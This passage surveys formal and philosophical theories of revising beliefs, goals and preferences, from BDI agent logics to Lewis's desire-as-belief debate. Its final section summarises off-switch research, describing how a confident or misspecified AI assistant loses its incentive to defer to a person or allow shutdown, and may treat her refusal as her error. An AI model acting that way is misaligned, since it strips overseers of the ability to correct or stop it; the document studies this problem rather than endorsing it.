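If the agent may change its beliefs, it assumes the other person knows better. The traveler already wants a present for his son but didn't know he could buy one, and now he believes he can. If he had thought he already had a present, he would give up that belief too.

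If costs are allowed to change, the cost of the action falls to zero. This fits the taxi example because the company is paying, but an instruction often doesn't lower an action's cost.

If desires may change, the agent adds the intended result to its desires and values it as highly as all its other desires together. The meeting is then worth 1,100 to the traveler, more than being in London. If he later learned that he couldn't both make the call and catch the flight, he would give up the trip, make the call and eat at home, for a benefit of 1,065. This is an extreme response to a request for a phone call. Grant and colleagues admit that the figure is arbitrary and allow any other value that makes the intention rational. Sometimes a higher value is necessary, because an action might cost more than all the agent's other desires are worth.

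An agent can also drop an intention because it is told to. In one example, somebody tells the traveler not to fly to London, and he obeys by giving up his belief that he can, even though the order is no evidence about whether he can. The 2020 theory of van Zee and colleagues rules this out by having the agent revise its strong beliefs independently of its intentions. Raising the cost of flying would represent the order better, and the model has an operation for that.

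### Doing without numbers

A set of twenty desires has more than a million subsets, so a designer can't list the value of each subset and needs a formula. Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012), in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, avoid values and costs because most languages for programming BDI agents don't support them. Their agent prefers intentions that it can carry out in a wider range of circumstances. Among those, it prefers to keep as many of its old intentions as possible.

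Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with $1,700. It intends to buy a laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and a printer, which will cost between $300 and $500. It can always afford either one but not always both. If it can only drop intentions, the theory allows it to drop either one. It would do better to change how it carries out the first intention and buy a laptop for $1,000 or less, which always leaves enough for the printer. They prefer this kind of change, provided that the agent alters its plans as little as possible.

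An agent that can only drop intentions may be too cautious under this ranking. If it could afford both items in every circumstance but one, it would still drop one of them, however unlikely that circumstance was. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that both their ranking and one that put the number of intentions first can give counterintuitive results. The agent also can't take into account that its owner needs the laptop more than the printer, which would require at least a ranking of its goals by importance.

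### Plans that take time

In the 2010 model, each action happens completely or not at all, never fails, and doesn't affect whether the agent can do the others. Leask, Alechina and Logan, in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, proposed GROVE ("Goals Reified Over Valid Executions"), a model that doesn't require actions to be all-or-nothing or independent of one another. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE* (2021), developed the model further.

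A GROVE agent has a library of plans for each goal. The steps of a plan are actions or smaller goals, which have plans of their own. From these the agent works out complete sequences of actions for each goal, then combines them into joint schedules that keep the steps of each plan in order. It discards any schedule in which one step destroys the conditions for a later one, and ranks the rest by preference. It then repeats three steps:

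1. It updates its beliefs.
2. It updates its goals, removing any that it believes it has achieved.
3. It finds the most preferred way to continue from what it has already done, and takes the first action.

Leask illustrates this with a cafeteria robot that has orders for a coffee and a tea. The customer who wanted coffee cancels just after the robot picks up a cup. The robot drops the schedules that include coffee and uses the cup for the tea instead of putting it down and starting again.

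The agent compares only the actions it has yet to take, so a half-finished plan has an advantage over one that it would have to start from the beginning. Suppose the traveler's friend calls when he has paid for the taxi and is halfway to the airport. In the 2010 model, taking the taxi still has a cost of 50, so he should get out and catch the bus unless somebody has corrected the figure. In GROVE, the fare no longer counts because he has already paid it, so he would normally stay in the taxi. This gives intentions a kind of stability that doesn't depend on ties. But the agent will still abandon a nearly finished plan for any continuation it prefers, and its preferences don't have to account for the trouble this causes other people.

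Under the assumptions of the 2010 model, Leask proves that a GROVE agent satisfies A1 to A4, and that it also satisfies A5 if it ranks schedules by benefit. When plans have several steps and the surroundings can change partway through, the agent always has a plan that looks feasible at the time, but it may not be able to finish that plan. If it has to abandon a plan, it can later resume where it stopped.

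Generating every schedule would usually take too long, so Leask also describes an agent that samples schedules at random. If it can examine b steps before it has to act, and the average schedule has l steps, it can look at about b/l schedules. Let p be the chance that a random schedule is both free of conflicts and good enough. The chance of finding at least one such schedule is

1 − (1 − p)^(b/l)

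If p is 5 per cent and schedules average 20 steps, a budget of 1,000 steps gives the agent 50 schedules and about a 92 per cent chance of success. To calculate p, Leask assumes that conflicts occur at random and that preferences follow a normal distribution. Real plans may not fit these assumptions, since two plans that need the same tool will conflict in predictable places. Leask suggests that the agent keep the best schedule from the previous round until it finds a better one, so that it doesn't change course whenever it draws a worse sample. The thesis leaves the preferences to the designer, and Leask had only partly implemented the model.

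### A desire that outlives its reason

When the traveler's colleague phones to say that she has left London, Grant and colleagues expect him to lose his desire to go. But their postulates for adding a belief require the agent's desires, values and costs to stay the same, so only its beliefs and intentions can change. If the traveler only adds the belief that she has left, being in London is still worth 1,000 to him and the taxi plan still has a benefit of 510, so he flies there even though she has gone.

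The paper gets the intended result by removing a desire, which is a separate operation. Once the traveler no longer wants to be in London, his best plan is to eat at home, for a benefit of 15, just as when the weather stops him flying. But nothing in the theory connects the phone call with the removal of the desire, and the formal language of the example has no sentence about where the colleague is. Grant and colleagues describe the separation of beliefs from desires and values as a simplification.

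A designer could partly avoid this problem by assigning value only to what the traveler wants for its own sake. Suppose he values seeing his colleague and believes he will see her if he goes to London. When she leaves, he gives up that belief. The trip no longer gets him anything he values, so he drops it under A5. The promise of dinner already works this way, since London becomes more attractive only because he believes he will eat well there. But the designer would have to trace every desire back to one that doesn't depend on a belief.

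GROVE has a similar gap. Its agent drops a main goal when it believes it has achieved the goal, or when a user or another agent asks it to. In the traveler's place, it would keep the goal of being in London until somebody told it to stop.

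## Giving up goals whose supporting beliefs have failed

In the 2010 model, the traveler still wants to be in London after his colleague has left, because the model doesn't connect his desires with his beliefs. The cognitive scientists Paglieri and Castelfranchi have worked out such connections in detail. *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (2006) starts from the principle that an agent can't adopt, keep or pursue a goal without beliefs that support it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi think BDI theories recognize too few kinds of supporting belief, mainly beliefs about means and about whether the goal is already true or impossible. Their own list, developed in a 2007 article of the same title, covers every stage from desire to intention.

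### From desire to intention

A goal passes through four stages on its way to action:

1. In activation, a belief prompts the agent to want something. The goal is now active, and the agent has a desire.
2. In evaluation, the agent considers whether there is anything for it to do. The goal becomes pursuable unless the agent believes that it is already true, will come true by itself or is impossible.
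3. In deliberation, the agent considers what the goal would cost and which other goals it conflicts with. If the goal survives, it is a chosen goal.
4. In checking, the agent looks for a way to act and for anything that would prevent it. If all is well, the goal is executive, and the agent can start.

An agent that loses a belief supporting a goal may have to give up that goal. If it loses a belief that was blocking a goal, it may be able to take that goal up again. The table applies this to the woman's goal of being at the meeting.

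| Stage | What she believes | Effect on the goal | If she learns that the belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The committee meets today, and she wants to be there whenever it meets | Supports it | She no longer has the goal |
| Evaluation | She is already in the right building | Blocks it | She has to get there after all |
| Evaluation | The committee is coming to her office | Blocks it | She has to get there after all |
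| Evaluation | Nothing will get her there in time | Blocks it | She can consider going again |
| Deliberation | The only ticket left costs $300 | Blocks it, if that is too much | She can choose to go |
| Deliberation | The meeting clashes with a dentist's appointment | Blocks it, if she prefers the dentist | She can do both |
| Deliberation | The committee will vote on her budget | Supports it against rival goals | She may prefer to do something else |
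| Checking | The nine o'clock train will get her there | Supports it | She keeps the goal and looks for another way |
| Checking | She is too ill to travel, or the station is closed | Blocks it | She can set out |

Each stage presupposes the earlier ones, so an agent who corrects a false belief should return the goal to the stage that relied on it. If the train is not running, she goes back only as far as checking. If the meeting was never worth attending because the committee won't vote on her budget, she goes back to deliberation. If the meeting was yesterday, she loses the goal at activation, and it no longer matters whether the train will get her to the city.

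Goals can clash in three ways. They may be impossible to achieve together, they may compete for the same time or money, or they may be two means to the same end, so that one is superfluous. For example, someone who has decided to take the train does not need a seat on the coach. If she then learns that the train is not running, the coach is no longer superfluous, and she can choose it.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi define an intention by combining these parts:

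FDI(p) if and only if C-GOAL(p) and C-GOAL(A) and Bel(A is a means to p)

FDI(p) is an intention to bring about p in the future, C-GOAL means "chosen goal", and A is an action. An intention to act now requires A to be an executive goal. Intention here consists of goals and a belief that connects them, whereas Bratman treated it as a basic state of mind. Unlike the diary entry "train, nine o'clock", the woman's intention in this sense includes the meeting as its target, so it ends when she gives up that target. She will then still want to catch the train only if she has another reason to.

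The account classifies beliefs better than it describes how goals change. Its definitions specify when an active goal becomes pursuable, chosen or executive, but not what makes a goal active, so only the general principle requires the woman to lose her goal when she learns the date. Paglieri and Castelfranchi listed the link between belief change and intention revision as future work, and left open whether emotions can activate goals without any belief. If emotions can, correcting a belief may not be enough to remove such a goal.

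### Goals adopted on request

Computer scientists have developed formal theories of goal change for a simpler case, in which an agent has a goal because somebody requested it. In *Goal Change*, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2005) represent what an agent wants as a set of possible futures. When somebody requests ψ, the agent removes the futures in which ψ doesn't come about, unless it already has a goal that conflicts with ψ. If the same person cancels the request, the agent puts those futures back, except any that a later request also removed. The agent doesn't need to rank its goals by entrenchment, because the history of requests determines the result.

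Their example is a program that schedules meetings. It asks each participant's software agent to adopt the goal that its owner attend, and an agent with a conflicting appointment declines. If any agent declines, the program cancels all its requests, and the agents that had accepted drop the goal.

Shapiro and colleagues describe a cancellation as restoring what the agent would have wanted if the request had never been made, but their definition doesn't quite do this. Suppose an agent accepts a one o'clock meeting, then declines a lunch at that hour, and the organizer later cancels the meeting. Without the meeting, the agent would have accepted the lunch. But the definition uses the conflicts that existed when each request arrived, so the lunch stays declined.

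The agent also keeps a goal that it knows is impossible. In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, Shapiro and Brewka correct both problems by separating requests from goals. The agent stores every request until somebody cancels it. Whenever its situation changes, it goes through the stored requests from highest to lowest priority and adopts each one that fits its beliefs and the goals it has already adopted.

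Suppose the chairman has asked the woman to attend, and she believes that no train or bus will get her there in time. She drops the goal of attending but keeps the request. If she then finds that she misread the bus timetable, she goes through her requests again and can readopt the goal. Shapiro and Brewka believed theirs was the first theory to allow for this. The man who cancelled his dentist's appointment in van Zee and colleagues' example could recover the appointment in the same way, since it would still be on his list.

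Their agent doesn't yet drop goals it has achieved, though they sketch how it could. It would keep a requested goal only as long as it believed the goal had been unmet ever since the request. If it wrongly believed it had succeeded, it would drop the goal, then take it up again when it discovered the mistake.

### Goals that wait for an obstacle to disappear

In *A Logical Account of Prioritized Goals and their Dynamics*, Khan and Lespérance apply a similar idea to all of an agent's goals, whether or not anybody requested them. They rank the goals in a single order without ties. The agent chooses the highest goal that it doesn't know to be impossible, then adds each lower goal that is consistent with what it has chosen so far. Goals that don't fit become inactive, but the agent keeps them.

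In one example, an agent wants to always be rich, always be happy, and get a PhD at some point. She can be both rich and happy until she goes bankrupt, but she can't combine the PhD with either.

| Goal, in order of priority | At first | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Always be rich | Active | Inactive, because it is impossible |
| Get a PhD | Inactive, because it conflicts with being rich | Active |
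| Always be happy | Active | Inactive, because it conflicts with the PhD |

The goal of doing a PhD becomes active again because the goal that blocked it has become impossible. Similarly, if the woman with the train had put aside the goal of having lunch with a neighbor because of the meeting, that goal would become active once she learned that the meeting was yesterday. Under the postulates of van Zee and colleagues, she would instead have to adopt it again as a new intention.

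The agent in the example also stops pursuing happiness, although she has not achieved it, still could, and never decided to give it up. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agent's chosen goals are therefore less stable than Bratman's intentions. They compare their agent to one whose override operates automatically whenever a better combination of goals becomes available, and they would like to control when this happens. The ranking gives each goal absolute precedence over every goal below it. If the PhD conflicted with ten lower goals, the agent would give up all ten, whereas Grant and colleagues' agent could compare the value of the ten with that of the PhD.

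Khan and Lespérance argue that a complete ranking of goals avoids a fault in Shapiro and Brewka's theory. In that theory, two goals may have equal priority, and the agent may switch from one to the other even though nothing relevant has happened.

Shapiro and Brewka account for mistakes better than Khan and Lespérance, who work with knowledge, which is always true, and leave false beliefs for future work. Their agent can learn that a goal has become impossible, but it can't discover that it was wrong to think it was impossible. Other work on goals also concentrates on changes in the world. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, write that agents typically need to revise their goals because their external situation has changed.

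### Goals held for the sake of other goals

The woman wants to catch the train only because she wants to attend the meeting. Cohen and Levesque could express this with their escape clause. In *Handling Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance instead store a subgoal ψ of a parent goal φ as the single goal "ψ and φ", ranked below φ. The woman's list then contains "attend the meeting" and, below it, "catch the train and attend the meeting".

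When an agent drops a goal, it also drops every stored goal that implies it. This has several consequences:

- If the woman gives up the meeting, she also gives up "catch the train and attend the meeting".
- If she gives up catching the train, she keeps the goal of attending the meeting.
- If she also wants to take the train to visit her sister, she has a separate entry, "catch the train and visit my sister". She keeps it when she gives up the meeting, so she still catches the train.

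A subgoal can also become inactive without the agent dropping anything. If the meeting was yesterday, she can't "catch the train and attend the meeting", so that subgoal becomes inactive along with its parent goal. Under postulate P5, she would have kept the intention.

The method seems less reliable when the agent achieves the parent goal in an unexpected way. In this theory, a goal shrinks as the agent completes parts of it, so "do a, then b" becomes "do b" once the agent has done a. Suppose a colleague drives the woman to the meeting before she has taken a train. The goal "take a train and attend the meeting" then shrinks to "take a train". Khan and Lespérance say that an agent should drop a subgoal once it has achieved the parent, but storing the two together doesn't appear to guarantee this.

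### Changing only part of a plan

An agent that is already carrying out a plan may want to keep as much of it as it can. Shapiro and colleagues' theory of conflicting intentions arranges plans in hierarchies of goals and subgoals, as GROVE does. In their example, an agent with $1,700 needs a laptop and a printer, and the printer may cost up to $500. The agent has begun to buy the laptop in a shop, which involves ordering and paying, and has chosen to order a Sony for up to $1,700. It could instead order a Lenovo for up to $1,000, or abandon the shop and buy a laptop on the web for up to $800.

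Either change leaves enough money for the printer. The agent prefers the Lenovo because it can then keep its current goal of placing an order in the shop and change only how it does so, whereas buying on the web would mean giving up that goal too. If the agent had only $1,400, it might not be able to afford both the Lenovo and the printer, and would then have to make the larger change and buy on the web. The rule measures closeness to the old plan by how many of the goals already in progress the agent keeps, and doesn't count the money it would save on the web.

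The agent can't easily undo such a change. When it switches to the Lenovo, it removes the Sony from its list of alternatives. If it then learns that it has $3,000 after all, the only other option left in that intention is the web. In Khan and Lespérance's theory, an inactive goal would still be available.

These plans are complete enough to have prices, but people often intend to do something before they have settled the details. Ortiz and Hunsberger, in *On the Revision of Dynamic Intention Structures*, represent an intention as a tree of actions, with variables for whatever the agent has not yet decided. When new information conflicts with the tree, the agent keeps what it can in this order:

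1. the actions, who does them and when, and how they fit together;
2. general conditions, such as "x is a truck";
3. choices of particular things, such as "x is Car39".

In one example, an agent preparing for a trip plans to get a truck and load it, and decides to rent the truck. It then chooses to rent Car39, which is a car. It drops the condition that the vehicle be a truck but keeps its intentions to rent and load a vehicle, so it now intends to load the car.

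Next the agent decides not to rent, so it deletes the renting action and the choice of Car39 stored with it. It still intends to get something and load it, but no longer has a particular kind of vehicle in mind. The agent gave up the condition about the truck only because of the car, but deleting the car doesn't restore that condition. The tree records how the actions fit together but not why the agent wanted a truck, so the agent can't work out whether it still needs one.

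A revision can affect other plans in the same way. For example, an agent might promise to use a particular hand truck to help somebody, then decide to use it for its own loading. If the loading has higher priority, the agent drops only the choice of that hand truck from its plan to help, and still intends to help using a different one.

### What agent programs do

Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, distinguishes a "goal-to-do", a procedure for the agent to run, from a "goal-to-be", a description of the state of affairs it should bring about. Most agent programming languages at the time had only the simpler goal-to-do. An agent that has only a procedure can finish it without achieving what it was for, or fail to finish it and not notice that another procedure would work.

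CAN, the language that Shapiro and colleagues use, groups alternative plans under a goal. Each plan has a condition that the agent must believe when it selects the plan. If the agent can't take the next step of its current plan, it tries another whose condition it believes. If there is none, the intention fails. An intention can therefore succeed, fail or continue, but the agent can't suspend it until an obstacle disappears.

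This works well when the woman's train is not running, because the program can switch to the bus, but it works badly when the meeting was yesterday. Suppose she selects the train on the condition that the meeting is today, and learns the true date on her way to the station. The program doesn't check the condition again, and nothing prevents the next step, so she carries on. The programmer could add a step that tests the date, but if the test fails, the program treats this as a failure of the train plan and looks for another way to the meeting. It gives up the goal only if every alternative also requires the meeting to be today.

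CANPLAN, a related language, keeps a goal until it succeeds or a failure condition becomes true. A programmer could make "the meeting is not today" such a condition. This kind of commitment suits main goals better than subgoals. If the woman wants to buy a ticket at the counter and the counter is closed until noon, she should use the machine instead of waiting.

Programs also tend to ignore conflicts between goals. According to Khan and Lespérance's *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language*, BDI languages with declarative goals don't consider an agent's other intentions when it selects a plan. They give an example in SR-APL, their language with prioritized goals. An agent has one blue, one green, one red and one yellow block. It wants one tower with green on top of a block that isn't yellow, and another with blue on top of a block that isn't red. It might plan to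 put green on blue for the first tower and blue on green for the second. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but the agent can't carry out both. Putting green on red and blue on yellow would achieve both goals. SR-APL requires an agent's plans to be consistent with one another and with its chosen goals.

Of the distinctions in Paglieri and Castelfranchi's list, programs best represent the link between means and ends, because they store each plan under the goal it serves. When a CAN agent abandons a plan, it automatically drops the plan's subgoals. Programs usually don't represent costs or values. In CAN, a goal is a label with no content, so the agent can't check its beliefs to see whether the goal is already true. Some languages give goals content, but as of 2012 Shapiro and colleagues knew of no implemented system in which an agent could hold explicit beliefs about the future. Without such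 beliefs, an agent can believe that the ticket counter is closed, but not that the committee will approve the budget whether or not anyone attends.

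## When the mistake concerns what is worth wanting

The woman has wanted a seat on the committee for years because she thinks holding office is worth something in itself, not for her budget or extra pay. This goal doesn't rest on a belief about trains, dates or votes, so she can't lose it by learning that such a belief is false. One day she decides that office was never worth wanting. Philosophers disagree about whether she has discovered a mistake or has only changed.

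### Hume and his opponents

In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". On his view, the woman who no longer wants the committee seat has changed her desires but has not corrected a mistake. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* defends a version of this view on which reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. If the woman wanted the seat because she wanted respect, she could reason herself out of wanting it on learning that nobody respects the committee. If she wants it for its own sake, she has no further desire to reason from.

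Hume's reason was that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, criticize the most influential modern version of this idea, on which beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires are supposed to make the world fit them. They recall Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his list. If "butter" is on the man's own list, he should change what he buys, not the list. On this view, a desire isn't mistaken just because the world fails to match it.

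Hume's opponents think that a rational person wants something because she believes it good. The philosopher David Lewis (1999) sides with Hume in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988. He describes a department that has to hire one of two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume concludes that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also want to hire the best candidate, and that this desire can move you even though it is "cold", meaning that you feel no enthusiasm for it.

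A Humean can probably explain any choice in this way, so examples like this one don't settle the dispute. Lewis therefore also tried to prove his opponents wrong.

### Lewis's argument

The view he attacked states that a rational agent wants A exactly as much as she believes that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) measures how much the woman wants A, from 0 to 1, and P is her degree of belief. A is either good or not, with nothing in between. If she is 70 per cent sure that having the seat would be good, she wants it to degree 0.7. Evidence could then correct any goal, since whatever lowered this probability would lower her desire.

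Lewis made two further assumptions. The agent responds to news by conditioning, and learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A. The second assumption has the name Invariance. Together with the formula, it has an awkward consequence. Once the woman learns that she has the seat, her desire for it must equal P(A is good | A). By Invariance, this is the same as her desire beforehand, which was P(A is good). So

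P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

Whether she gets the seat must therefore be independent of whether it would be good. An agent can meet this condition and then violate it after learning something ordinary. Suppose the woman treats these two questions as independent and gives "yes" a probability of one half for each. A friend who knows both answers then tells her only that at least one is "yes".

| Does she get the seat? | Would it be good? | Probability at first | Probability after the news |
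|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the seat would be good has risen from one half to two thirds. But it is good in only one of the two remaining cases in which she gets it, so the probability that it is good given that she gets it is still one half. The formula and Invariance require these two probabilities to be equal.

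Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that news can make the degree of desire and the probability of goodness differ widely, so the formula fails even if it only requires them to be close or proportional. In 1988 John Collins proved a similar result about belief revision without probabilities.

Lewis concluded that his opponents must give up either conditioning or their formula, and should give up the formula. Graham Oddie called the argument "a massive problem for realism about value", the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them.

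### What the replies give up

The friend's news only ruled out a case in which the woman doesn't get the seat. It is odd that this should make her want the seat more. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a different formula, which ignores such cases:

V(A) = P(A is good | A)

In the example this gives one half before the news, after it, and when she learns that she has the seat. Price keeps both conditioning and Invariance. He gives up only the claim that desire matches the plain probability of goodness, and the example suggests that this was never a good claim.

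Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's 1996 answer. Lewis argued that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the sentence "something objectively good happens". Since G is the same for everyone, rational people who started from the same probabilities and had the same evidence would all have the same desires. Lewis didn't try to refute this. He said it was a form of opposition to Hume but "not the right form", because the opponents he had in mind allow that equally rational and well-informed people may want different things.

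Campbell thinks Price could let each person have her own G. Evidence might then show the woman that a seat on the committee falls short of her standard, but not that the standard itself was wrong.

Campbell also defends the original formula. He argues that anyone who accepts it must give "A is good" the same probability as "something good happens, given A", so the two questions in the table can't vary independently. But this requires a sentence whose probability always equals a conditional probability, and Lewis argued in 1976 that no such sentence exists. Campbell acknowledges the difficulty and replies that Lewis's earlier argument is controversial.

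Hájek and Pettit instead question whether "A is good" keeps the same content when the agent's beliefs change. On some theories of ethics, "the seat would be good" means roughly "I approve of my having the seat". The sentence's meaning then depends on the speaker's state of mind. The friend's news changes that state, so the sentence may then mean something different, and its new probability can match her desire. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy".

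The reply also makes it harder to call a goal mistaken. If the woman says at forty that office is worth having and at fifty that it isn't, both statements may be true, because each reports her attitude at the time. Hájek and Pettit discuss the same problem for two people who disagree. They suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has formed an attitude badly. The woman could perhaps think that her younger self made a mistake of this kind in coming to approve of office.

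Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate facts from values. They describe each possible situation as a pair (w, v), where w contains all the facts and v settles what is good, and they multiply the probabilities:

P(w, v) = P(w) · P(v)

If A is a purely factual sentence and "A is good" a purely evaluative one, the two are then independent. Lewis's original formula and Invariance both hold for such sentences as long as all the agent's news is purely factual. But the friend's news concerns both whether the woman gets the seat and whether the seat would be good. It makes the two sentences dependent, as the table shows, so the formula and Invariance can no longer both hold.

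Even this limited consistency has a serious drawback, because it means that no fact is evidence about what is good. The woman could find out exactly what committee members do all day without changing her belief that office is worth having. She could revise that belief only if she learned something evaluative. For a person with a misguided goal, this is nearly as discouraging as Hume's view.

Bradley and List allow that facts and values can be correlated, and argue that where they are, there is no reason to accept Invariance. Suppose you are bad at the 100 metres but good at the high jump. You may prefer that judges of athletic ability give more weight to jumping. If you then learned, to your surprise, that you were going to run very fast, you might prefer that they give more weight to running. What you expect to be true affects which standards you would like to be correct, so learning a fact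 can reasonably change your evaluation of it.

A further reason to reject Invariance comes from the decision theory that Lewis himself was using, which Richard Jeffrey had developed. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, explain that V in this theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be. It is no news at all that either A or not-A is true, so the theory usually gives this a value of zero:

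V(A) · P(A) + V(not A) · P(not A) = 0

Suppose the woman's chance of getting the seat is 50 per cent, and that V is 1 for getting it and −1 for not getting it. If her chance rises to 90 per cent, V falls to 0.2 for getting the seat and to −1.8 for not getting it. The difference is still 2, so she cares about the seat as much as before. But she now expects to get it, so hearing that she has it would be less welcome. Once she is certain, V(A) is zero, so learning A normally changes V(A), contrary to Invariance.

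Bradley and Stefánsson still reject Lewis's simple formula, for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the formula you want to save her to a degree of nearly 1. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, so you should want that to a degree of nearly 2. But the formula equates degrees of desire with probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With six friends in the water, under the formula you could be at most about one-sixth sure that saving any particular one would be good.

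The obvious remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person wants things in proportion to how good she expects them to be. If the woman thinks the seat is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, its expected goodness is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she should prefer not to have it. Broome argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans can accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent with decision theory, but only if the content of sentences about value isn't fixed. That condition reintroduces part of Hájek and Pettit's reply.

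Others tried to avoid Lewis's proof by turning to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argue that the proof fails in that theory. Williams (2010) shows in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of the proof still work on some formulations of the theory, and he objects to the one formulation that avoids them.

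Lewis's proof thus refutes one formula but doesn't settle whether evidence can correct a basic goal. The replies show that beliefs about worth could guide desires without contradiction, but they don't show what would count as evidence that office isn't worth having. They also don't refute Hume, because, as Bradley and Stefánsson note, a Humean can accept that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about what would satisfy her. On that view, the woman could be wrong about whether office would satisfy her, and serving for a year would give her good evidence.

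### Theories of preference change

Logicians have described how preferences change without first deciding whether preferences can be mistaken. In Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 theory, which is modelled on AGM, the agent takes in a new preference, such as "a free afternoon is better than a committee meeting", and changes its old preferences as little as consistency allows. The theory doesn't connect preferences with beliefs, so it describes the change the same way whether the woman has discovered an error or grown bored.

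In 2007 Richard Bradley extended Jeffrey's rule for revising probabilities to cover preferences as well. His agent starts with a change in some of its attitudes and works out what this implies for the others. Bradley held that the agent can make the first change by making up its mind, and that its information and existing desires need not determine the result. The woman can therefore reach a new judgement about office and revise her other preferences to fit. The theory applies equally well whether or not she regards this as correcting an error.

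In *From belief change to preference change*, Lang and van der Torre distinguish four possible meanings of "preference change". The examples here concern the woman's preference for going to committee meetings.

- She learns a new fact, for instance that the committee never votes on anything.
- The world changes, as when the committee loses its powers.
- She changes, perhaps by growing older.
- Her preferences change by themselves.

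They develop the case they find most natural, in which the agent learns a new fact. Their methods combine a way of revising plausibility orderings with a rule for interpreting preferences between sentences. Suppose the woman prefers a meeting to a free afternoon if the most plausible situation with a meeting is better than the most plausible one without. At first she expects a vote, so she prefers the meeting. When she learns there won't be one, the most plausible meeting becomes a dull one, and she prefers the free afternoon. She always ranked a dull meeting below a free afternoon, so she has changed only her beliefs about which situation to expect.

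Of these theories, Lang and van der Torre's comes closest to treating preference change as a response to a discovered error, but the error is about the facts. Other logicians let an event such as a command or a suggestion change the ranking of situations directly. Van Benthem's *For Better or for Worse* (2008) recounts how this approach arose in Amsterdam and Stanford. An agent that changes its ranking because of a command changes its preferences without finding anything wrong with the old ones.

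### A goal the agent has to find out

Some AI researchers have proposed agents that don't know exactly what their goal is and have to estimate it from evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is supposed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and let her switch it off if she objects.

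Suppose the woman has a software assistant that could accept the committee seat for her. It assigns probability 0.6 to the seat being worth 10 to her and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. She knows which value is correct, and she will approve accepting the seat only if it is worth having.

| What the assistant does | Result if the seat is worth 10 | Result if the seat is worth −20 | Expected value |
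|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks her | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking gives the better of the other two results in each column, so on average it can't be worse than either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, provided the person always decides correctly. If the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad, asking is strictly better.

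The assistant gains from its uncertainty only because it can learn about the seat's value. If it had no way to learn, it would behave exactly as if it were sure the seat was worth −2, the average of the two possible values. An ordinary agent with a fixed goal can't learn in this way either, because nothing it observes counts as evidence about what the goal should have been.

The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking first 40.5. Asking gains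 nothing when Rob is certain what the hotel is worth to Alice.

A certain agent that also thinks the person might make a mistake does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. To study such cases, they let the person approve an act of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

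where a higher β means more erratic decisions. With β = 10, the woman would approve a seat worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth −20 about 12 per cent of the time. Asking her would be worth about 3.4 instead of 6. If she decided by tossing a coin, it would be worth −1, and the assistant should do nothing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person sends the robot signals about her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

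A designer can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants asks more readily but is less useful, and they recommend that its uncertainty match the evidence. Such an agent will grow confident as evidence accumulates and have less reason to ask, which is harmless if it has become confident of the right thing.

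Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent that starts with the wrong probabilities, or the wrong model of what people value, may not converge on the true goal, however much it learns. Suppose the assistant assigns zero probability to the woman disliking office. It can't explain her refusal as a sign that the seat is bad for her, because conditioning never raises a probability from zero. It will conclude that she made a mistake or pressed the wrong button.

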